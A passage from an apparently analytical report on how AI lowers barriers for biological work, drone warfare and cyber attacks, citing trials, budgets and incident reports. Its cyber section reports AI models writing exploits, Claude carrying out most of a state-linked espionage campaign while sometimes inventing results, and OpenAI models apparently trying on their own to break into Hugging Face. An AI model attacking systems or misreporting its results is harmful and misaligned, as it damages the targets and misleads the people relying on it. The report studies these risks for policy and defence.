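In an invented example, 1,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and ten trained people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. If AI doubles everyone's chance, it adds 0.001 expected successes among the novices and 0.01 among the trained people. AI would have to multiply the novices' chance by 11 to add as much risk through them as it adds by doubling the trained people's chance. With 100,000 novices, doubling everyone's chance would add 0.1 expected successes among the novices, ten times as many as among the trained people.

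The dispute therefore depends on how many novices and how many trained biologists would try, and on how close to zero the novices' unaided chance of success is. Trials can measure k, and the Active Site trial measured p for some of the steps, but no trial can measure how many people want to try. The case for watching novices is that there are many of them and nobody vets them, whereas trained biologists mostly work in institutions where colleagues might notice. But trained biologists could attempt things that no novice could, so each success might do more damage.

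Reported cases of actual use mostly involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, says that some belonged to state-backed research groups. Research that could support a weapon does not prove a weapons project, and five cases from one company's customers are not a representative sample. Novices may also be undercounted, because their questions may be harder to tell from a student's. But the cases show that skilled people are already using the models.

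Novices and trained teams need separate entries when capabilities are sorted by the resources they require. A novice who wants to repeat known work still lacks practice and judgement, and there is only weak evidence so far that AI supplies them. A trained team working outside its speciality already has the practice, and there is much stronger evidence that AI supplies the knowledge it lacks. A capable university department, or a small state with one, is therefore closer to passing this check than one would conclude from the novice trial alone.

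### Agents, design tools and automated laboratories

All of these trials put a person between the model and the experiment. Developers are now reducing the person's part, in two ways.

A model can direct research while people do the lab work. OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a routine laboratory procedure, and scientists carried them out and reported the results. After several rounds, the procedure was 79 times as efficient. The model learned from failed experiments, which is part of the troubleshooting that takes a person years to learn. But the scientists were professionals, so the experiment does not show that a novice could have followed the same instructions.

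The other is to automate the lab work. Scientific American reported on a system that joined an OpenAI model to an automated laboratory, ran more than 36,000 tests in two months, and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% from an earlier benchmark. In *BioMARS 2.0* (November 2026), Qiu, Huang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China presented what they call a robotic biologist, which is meant to plan experiments and adapt them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that software built around a model can raise its abilities, so a test of the model alone may understate what a working system can do.

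Automation removes some of the need for hands-on skill. The protein work suited machines because it consisted of mixing liquids in thousands of combinations and measuring the results. A laboratory that can do this is expensive and needs its own engineers, and its operator can see what customers order. For now, anyone relying on automation instead of skill therefore needs access to such a laboratory, which a company or government can control more easily than skill. That would change if general-purpose laboratory robots became cheap.

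Design tools are a different kind of AI from chatbots. They learn from biological data to predict what a protein will do or to propose new ones, and they matter mainly for making something new. Their designs have to be tested, so the tools first benefit people with a laboratory. Access to data may further limit who benefits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes companies such as Isomorphic Labs building stronger tools on private data, and warns that this could concentrate advanced abilities in well-resourced firms. But general models are catching up on part of this work. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview nearly matched leading experts at one sequence design task when it had a small amount of experimental data.

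Designing new agents is therefore likely to remain limited to states and large companies for longer than work on known agents, which depends on published knowledge and skills that people can practise.

### A barrier that nobody can lock up

Unlike chips and data, skill has no owner who can withhold it, so governments have tried to control it through the people who have it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their know-how abroad. That was possible because the scientists were a limited group that officials could identify.

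When the know-how comes from a hosted model, the company that runs it can check who is asking. Anthropic sells its newest model in two versions. Everyone can use the one with strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research have to apply for the other (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Neither arrangement stops a person from practising the hands-on work. As models take over more of the work that used to need experience, the remaining checks are on things an actor has to buy, such as DNA made to order, and those checks do not depend on the buyer's skill.

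## Check for hardware and organisation: autonomous weapons and military systems

The fifth check is whether the actor can obtain the machines a capability needs and organise people to use them. Most of the evidence comes from military systems, because governments publish defence budgets and wars test the equipment those budgets pay for. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target without further human action, requires more than recognition software.

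### Money and the ability to reorganise

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) offers the best-known account of why some weapons spread and others do not. Under its adoption-capacity theory, a state or armed group can copy a military innovation only if it can pay for it and change how it recruits, trains and fights. The first requirement, financial intensity, is high when each unit is expensive and no civilian market shares the cost of development. The second is organisational capital, which Horowitz expects to find in younger organisations that experiment and define their purpose broadly.

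An innovation spreads slowly if either requirement is high, but the two favour different actors.

| Cost | Reorganisation needed | Who adopts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A few rich states, over decades | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states that are already powerful | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | New, flexible actors before established ones | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Almost everyone, quickly | Hobby drones used for scouting |

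The first three examples are Horowitz's own. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to change whom it recruits, and its experienced fighters become less important. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while many newer ones did. In an exchange on the online scholarly forum H-Diplo, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that a group's age is a poor measure of its flexibility and that its size would be a better one. Neither age nor size is enough to tell whether an armed group could adopt a new weapon, so an analyst should look at how the group makes decisions.

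In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli argued that capable military drones are difficult to design and make even for rich countries, and that Britain, France and Germany had all struggled. Many scholars at the time expected drones to spread fast because they looked cheap and used commercial parts. Germany had cancelled its Euro Hawk surveillance drone in 2013, after spending more than €500 million, when it became clear that certifying the aircraft for civilian airspace would cost hundreds of millions more.

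In *Are we really entering the age of drone warfare* (2016), Gilli and Gilli argued that countries also need bases, communications, analysts and commanders to make a drone useful in a war. They concluded that the cost and complexity of this support would stop many countries from using drones in military operations. In *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they added that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time.

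### Cheap drones with onboard tracking

Drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Many of them are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports that Germany paid for 50,000 drones from the company that made the $400 drone. If they all cost $400, the order came to $20 million, which is about the price of the helicopter.

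The AI in these drones usually handles only part of an attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists its functions as target recognition, tracking and navigation, including the last stretch of the flight, and adds that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. A person usually chooses the target, and the software then keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link, which tends to happen close to the enemy. According to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the equipment is an add-on module that sometimes consists of a camera and a chip. Some modules cost less than $100.

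With this help, units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, makes this comparison in a CSIS study covered by Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). At $400 each, nine drones cost $3,600, while two drones, each with a $100 module, cost $1,000. The $2,600 saved is small next to the price of a tank, so the main benefit is that a unit needs far fewer flights and skilled pilots for the same result.

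Ukraine built the models behind these modules by further training publicly available ones on battlefield data that it controls. They are far from reliable. They detect about 70% of enemy hardware, according to a developer's or official's figure reported in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The same article reports that some early AI targeting systems did not work well, and the head of one company that makes the modules wants standard tests because buyers cannot easily compare the modules.

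Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Even if a control could remove AI from small drones, much of the capability would therefore remain.

### What armed groups have done

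The Islamic State showed as early as 2016 that a non-state group could carry out air attacks with hobby drones, which it bought through a network of companies in several countries and adapted to drop small munitions. Don Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts the peak at 60 to 100 such attacks a month in 2017. The head of US Special Operations Command said that the Iraqi advance on Mosul nearly stopped on a day when about 70 drones were in the air.

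The attacks declined within months as the coalition brought in jammers, bombed the workshops and retook the territory. At its height, the group also had tens of thousands of fighters and governed cities, so it ranked well above a "small group" on the ladder of actors. It could adopt the weapon early because hobby drones cost little and it did not have to persuade an air force to accept them, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

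The Houthi movement in Yemen went further, with long-range drones and missiles. From November 2023 it attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, and large shipping companies sent their vessels round Africa instead. The Houthis never controlled the sea, and the US Navy shot down most of what they launched, but enough attacks succeeded to frighten insurers and shipowners. United Nations experts traced much of the arsenal to Iran, which supplied parts and designs despite a UN arms embargo.

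Neither campaign depended on AI of the kind Ukraine uses. The Islamic State relied on shops for its hardware, while the Houthis relied on a state. A group without a state sponsor can probably buy the small drones and the tracking modules, but would find it much harder to acquire large numbers of weapons that fly a thousand kilometres.

### What a state has to put together

A coordinated swarm is a group of drones that share what they detect and divide the work among themselves. This is harder than a drone light show, where a computer plans every route in advance and nobody jams the signals. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units using swarm software from the company Swarmer usually flew three drones together, and that the company had tested 25. A company that can work with military units at war can therefore already develop small swarms.

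The United States has tried a much larger scale. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China. According to DroneXL (2026), it struggled to meet its targets, and the Wall Street Journal revealed a series of failed tests. Defense One (2026) attributes its difficulties to the lack of a permanent home and steady funding, and to criticism in Congress. In late 2025 the Pentagon merged Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

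That office had $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) points out that the request exceeds Ukraine's entire defence budget. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown of the main part, $53.6 billion:

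- $16.9 billion to buy drones and other unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack
- $4.5 billion for software that lets systems work together
- $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel

Less than a third of the money would buy the drones, and most of the rest would go to the supporting architecture that Gilli and Gilli described. The funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that the regular defence bills before Congress in September covered only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion, because the administration wants the rest through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure.

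Reorganising an army takes more than money. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his view that the lesson from Ukraine is "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than any single type of drone. The plan includes new career paths for soldiers who operate robots. Each service will also set up a matching command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the Army's.

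The Pentagon aims for its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon must first nominate a commander and agree on legal powers with Congress, though the secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes. So the world's richest military expects to have an initial organisation for mass drone warfare four years after announcing Replicator. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises how slowly American training and doctrine have absorbed the lessons of recent wars. The committee calls for improvements but, like Horowitz, argues that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone".

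Running many systems together also takes command software and people who know how to use it. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the systems that support Ukraine's drones, including Delta, a battle-management system, and analysis software from the American company Palantir. Some operations need far more organisation. After Iran shot down an American fighter in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The CSIS essay uses the case to argue for replacing crews with robots, but the rescue also required a level of organisation that very few states have.

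National missile defence is even further beyond what a small actor could attempt. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield like the proposed Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Golden Dome's official budget is $185 billion, which may cover a shorter period and fewer activities. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) reports that most of the expense comes from the 7,800 satellites needed to destroy ten intercontinental missiles soon after launch.

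That is 780 satellites for each missile, because satellites in low orbit keep moving and only a few are close enough at the right moment. Better AI would hardly change the ratio. Even then, a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm the system. Novelly (2026), in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, reports doubts about its cost and effectiveness. In November, Senate appropriators cut the year's $17 billion request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

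### Which barriers have fallen

The war in Ukraine contradicts part of what Gilli and Gilli expected in 2016. Commercial parts and wartime production have lowered several barriers, though more for some actors than for others.

| Barrier | What has changed | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a strike drone | Commercial parts brought it to about $400 | Everyone, including armed groups |
| Control under jamming | Tracking modules and fibre-optic cable | Everyone who can buy them |
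| Pilot skill | Software handles the last stretch of the flight | Groups with few trained pilots |
| Mass production | Factories work at wartime scale and have begun to export | States, and groups that states supply |
| Development time | Companies go from idea to production in about two years | Companies and small states |
| Finding distant targets, command of large forces | Some commercial help, such as satellite images | Mainly states |
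| Defence against ballistic missiles | Little | Major states |

Production has changed most. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Its companies also export drones, and the US military has placed a repeat order, according to Safronov's *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones* (2026). Frankenburg Technologies began work on a low-cost interceptor missile in 2024 and had it in production by September 2026 (Defense Express, *How Fast Can Cheap Interceptor Missile Against Jet-Powered Drones Go*). Small states can now buy within months weapons that Gilli and Gilli thought they would need years to develop.

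However, Ukraine's success does not refute the argument about organisation, because Ukraine is a country at war that has a large army, skilled engineers and foreign money. Evidence from earlier wars also supports the argument. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not revolutionised air warfare, because both sides still had to find and hide from each other, and a competent air defence could cope. They wrote before drones became so numerous, which weakens their conclusion about air defence more than their point about the skill needed to combine weapons. An armed group can acquire the drones in the first row of the table this year, but it would have to become something like an army to use thousands of them in a coordinated campaign.

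### Reading too much into a price

The first of two opposite mistakes about the $400 drone is to treat a cheap component as a whole force. An analyst makes this mistake by multiplying $400 by a thousand and concluding that a militia could field an air force for $400,000. The $400 price leaves out the pilot, the scouts who found the helicopter, the explosives and all the drones that missed. Artem Veselov argues in Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026) that the cheapest drone rarely produces the cheapest result. In an invented example, a $400 drone that succeeds once in ten flights costs $4,000 per success, while an $800 drone that succeeds every second time costs $1,600.

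The opposite mistake is to conclude from an expensive programme that nobody can build a crude version. A trillion-dollar missile shield does not show that only superpowers can have air defence, since Ukraine shoots down attack drones with interceptor drones that cost about $1,000. Armed groups had been carrying out drone attacks for seven years when Replicator began, so its troubles did not show that such attacks were beyond them. The first check, which asks what level of performance the harm needs, helps avoid both errors. Closing a shipping lane took a few hits among many launches, but defeating an American carrier group would require much higher performance.

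### Missile controls and the drones that fall beneath them

Export controls work best on large systems. In 1987 seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement whose members apply common export rules. It now has 35 members, but it operates without a treaty and cannot punish them. Its strictest rule, Category I, covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, because its founders wanted to stop the spread of vehicles that could deliver a nuclear warhead. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting these systems. Category II covers less capable systems, including drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres with smaller payloads, and members decide those cases one at a time.

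| System | Rough payload and range | Treatment under the regime's text |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg, 1,850 km | Category I |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 50 kg, over 1,000 km | Category II |
| First-person-view drone | A few kg, tens of km | Below the range limit |

The regime has a respectable record on ballistic missiles. Argentina, under American pressure and with parts becoming harder to buy, abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s and then joined the regime. Few companies could make large rocket motors and guidance equipment, so there was a real chokepoint to control. The controls failed where a supplier stayed outside the regime, as when North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

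Restraint by some drone suppliers mostly sent buyers to others. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2020) found that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of them bought from China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States then loosened its reading of the regime's rules. In 2020 it began treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, and in 2025 it decided to review large drones much as it reviews crewed aircraft. The figures show that armed drones were no longer scarce, but not that the rules had no effect, and some of China's buyers might have found another supplier anyway.

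Controls on components have done no better against the long-range drones that Iran designed and Russia now makes. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined captured drones in Kyiv in 2022 and found parts from more than 70 manufacturers, about four-fifths of them American. Most were ordinary electronics that a sanctioned buyer can get through a middleman. The sanctions probably raised the price, but Russia still launches these drones in large numbers.

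For the smallest drones, the remaining options are pressure on sellers and defence against the drones themselves. In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer DJI programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State could get round this kind of access control by altering the drones or buying another make. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but an armed group would not be a party to them.

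Defence has adapted faster than the export rules, partly because the old methods became unaffordable. The American budget request for 2027 comes to about $4.4 million for each Patriot interceptor listed by the Congressional Research Service, about 4,400 times the price of a Ukrainian interceptor drone. *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days of the war with Iran. A cheap interceptor still needs radar or another way to find its target, so it suits states and well-funded companies better than towns or hospitals.

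The advantage does not last, either. By September 2026 Ukraine was destroying 55% of Russia's newer jet-powered drones, so nearly half still got through. President Zelenskyy said captured documents showed that Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

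## Break an operation into its parts: cyber attacks

For cyber attacks, an analyst has to apply the five checks to each part of the operation. Most operations have five parts, and sabotage of machinery adds a sixth:

- finding a flaw in software that the target uses
- turning the flaw into a working attack
- gaining access to the target's network
- staying hidden inside it
- understanding the physical process, such as how a water plant runs, if the aim is to damage it
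- managing people and infrastructure, such as the servers the attackers work from, for months

AI models have improved fastest at finding flaws and writing attacks. The evidence on the other parts is thinner and more mixed.

### Stuxnet and the baseline before AI

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers spent about six months writing it, not counting testers and managers. That is two and a half to five person-years, close to the three that the Nth Country physicists spent on their bomb design.

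As with the bomb, much of the difficulty lay outside the design. The developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on similar centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who analysed the code, estimated that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

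Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) disputes the common view that cyber weapons favour the weak. Lindsay argued that only strong states could supply the intelligence, planning and testing that Stuxnet took, and that even they gained little. The program destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet was unusually difficult, however, so it doesn't show that every cyber attack needs a state. Criminals can lock a hospital's files without the specialist knowledge of centrifuges that Stuxnet required.

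Max Smeets's *No Shortcuts* (2022) lists five things that a military cyber force needs: people, exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), other tools, infrastructure and organisation. Smeets considers people the most important, including administrators, linguists and lawyers as well as hackers. He thinks public debate pays too much attention to secret flaws. Dozens of governments had set up military cyber commands by then, and he found that most had struggled to do much with them. If he is right, an AI model that is excellent at finding flaws removes a barrier that was rarely a state's biggest.

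### Finding a flaw and making it work

Finding a flaw and turning it into an attack are separate jobs. One example is PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif developed working attacks with the help of AI.

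AISI tracks this kind of skill by task length, as METR does for software, but requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that spring, then beat both trends. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, while Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

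AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the test can no longer measure the limits of the best models. It also has few human timings for the longest tasks. AISI could not tell whether the spring results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Later evidence slightly favours a single jump. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks. But a model cannot improve much on a test that its predecessor nearly passed, so the tests may partly explain the modest gains.

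ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures only the second job. It gives a model a known flaw and records how far it gets towards a working attack. The 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In the joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

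These scores give credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3's 32.2% is not the share of attacks it completed. The most serious result is an attack that can run any code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it for 20 on average. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found no verified success by Kimi K3 on the hardest tasks, though the model sustained long operations much more reliably than GLM-5.2.

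The gap in usable skill may be smaller than the gap in scores, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, while ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at writing them because its developer trained it on answers from Claude, which refuses advanced requests of this kind. If so, distillation passes on general ability faster than attack skill. However, open-weight models have been only four to seven months behind on cyber tests overall.

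Much widely used software is easier to attack than Chrome. The security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in WordPress, a program for building websites. In just over ten hours, the model found a critical flaw and developed a working attack for about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. Attackers later used what it found against real sites (CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*). The researcher who set the task was a professional who knew what to ask for, but almost anyone could afford the $25.

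### The PHP alarm of October 2026

Calif reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. The foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before it published them on 21 October. Many people, including Whittaker, expected mass break-ins once attackers could study the fixes, and some Japanese banks went offline.

A day later the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. Germany's cyber security agency called the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks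 remain elusive*).

Counts from the following days fit the same pattern. GreyNoise, a company that runs its own decoys, had recorded 209,276 attempts by 28 October and confirmed two successes, both from one attacker (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, though many attempts may have reached decoys that were not vulnerable.

The attackers who did succeed were more selective. The security company Dream described a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese group, partly because the attackers used Chinese-language tools and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. They listed 240 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, and broke into 24. On 22 they only left a way to return later. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government (Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug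 exploitation emerge*). They used an attack that was not public and that they had tailored to that make of firewall. Dozens of experts had told Greig's news outlet that most attackers would have to tailor their attacks.

In another case, attackers reached password data at a European government body and left signs that they had used AI agents (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)). Amazon also saw some exploitation before the fixes were public, and Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had a head start.

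Nearly 30 million servers still lacked the repairs two weeks after their release, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same route. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The early repairs and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws both helped limit the damage, and the record does not show which helped more. But an attack that worked on one PHP server plainly did not yet work on most of them, and the people who extended it to most servers in October were skilled and patient.

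### Gaining access

Attackers who have a working exploit often still need to get access to the target. In May 2026 Google's security researchers reported that criminals had probably used AI to write an exploit for a popular administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's second login check, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Google and the software's maker disclosed the flaw before the criminals could carry out the mass attack they had planned (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026).

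Many intruders can get in through flaws that are already known. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), issued by ten agencies from seven countries, describes a campaign by hackers linked to the Chinese government. The advisory lists eight flaws, all dating from between 2014 and 2023. Even these state-linked hackers were getting in because organisations had not installed old patches. Small groups have been able to exploit unpatched flaws for years, and AI mainly lets them try more targets.

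AISI's simulated networks leave this part out, because they start with the attacker inside. A high score on them therefore doesn't show whether a model can break into a particular company's network.

### Staying hidden

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version succeeded in six of ten. The simulated network has no defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. AISI is building harder simulations that include monitoring and a live response.

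Nobody has yet published a good measurement of how well models avoid detection, but that does not show that they are bad at it. Spending more on computing may help less with this than with other parts of an operation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that each tenfold increase in computing let models complete a similar number of extra steps, with no sign of levelling off. But on a network with defenders, every extra attempt is another chance for somebody to notice the attack.

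In one of the few public cases with a real defender, OpenAI models tried on their own in the summer of 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fought them off with considerable effort and with help from open-weight models, according to The Decoder.

Attackers who use a hosted model have to hide from the company that runs it as well as from their target, while attackers with an open-weight model have to hide only from the target. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign described below by monitoring its own customers, before most of the victims knew about it.

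### Understanding the physical process

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, is an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery. The later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so (AISI). This is real progress on a part of cyber operations that once seemed to require a state. But Cooling Tower has only seven steps, and the developers of Stuxnet had to learn how a secret plant worked, which no training data described.

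Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against nine Mexican government bodies. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used the models to identify and target the control systems of a water utility. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January but never broke into the control systems (Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*). Later attackers may succeed, especially since these models predate the spring jump, and this one had already used AI to reach the boundary between the office network and the control systems.

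### People and infrastructure over months

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded against a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The group relied mostly on publicly available tools. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people still had to check them.

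The campaign shows that a model can replace much of the labour of hackers at keyboards, which was the largest item in Smeets's list. People still chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and decided what the stolen information was worth. Those people apparently worked for a state, so the case is better evidence for AI making a state's staff more productive than for AI letting amateurs manage without a staff. The Mexican campaign may be closer to what a small actor could do, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

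Infrastructure has changed less. The hackers in the October 2026 advisory relied on hands-on operators, large networks of hijacked computers and a company called Integrity Technology Group. A model can write the software to run such a network, but somebody has to acquire the machines, pay for servers and replace whatever the police seize. Criminal organisations do this too, so running such a network takes a standing organisation but not necessarily a government.

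### Where defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and they need fewer of the parts that an attack requires. A software company has its own source code, can test it openly and does not have to break into anything. Once it repairs a flaw and its customers install the repair, no attacker can use that flaw against them. In a two-week sprint, AISI staff and a range of frontier models found and fixed several real weaknesses, working on a test copy of AISI's own research platform. Model developers can add to defenders' advantage by giving them early access to new models.

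AI helps defenders less where nobody is available to make repairs. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation now receives more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. A model can find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, and the owners of the 30 million unpatched servers may not have known that their machines ran PHP. Large technology companies are therefore likely to gain more from AI than small firms, hospitals and town councils.

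### Rating an operation by its easiest part

The parts of a cyber attack differ too much in the resources they need for a single rating. A model may find flaws for $25, but it doesn't follow that anyone can now black out a city.

| Part | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Who can manage it now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A critical WordPress flaw and a working attack for about $25 | Small actors, for much common software |
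| Making a working attack | 20 of 41 Chrome flaws for the leading closed models, none for Kimi K3 | Small actors for easy targets, skilled teams for hard ones |
| Gaining access | Campaigns still succeed with flaws up to 12 years old | Small actors, against badly maintained networks |
| Staying hidden | Almost no tests with defenders present | Mainly states and professional groups |
| Understanding the physical process | Three of ten attempts in a simulation, failure at a real water utility | Mainly states |
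| People and infrastructure | AI did 80% to 90% of the work in one state campaign | Criminal organisations and states, with fewer staff than before |

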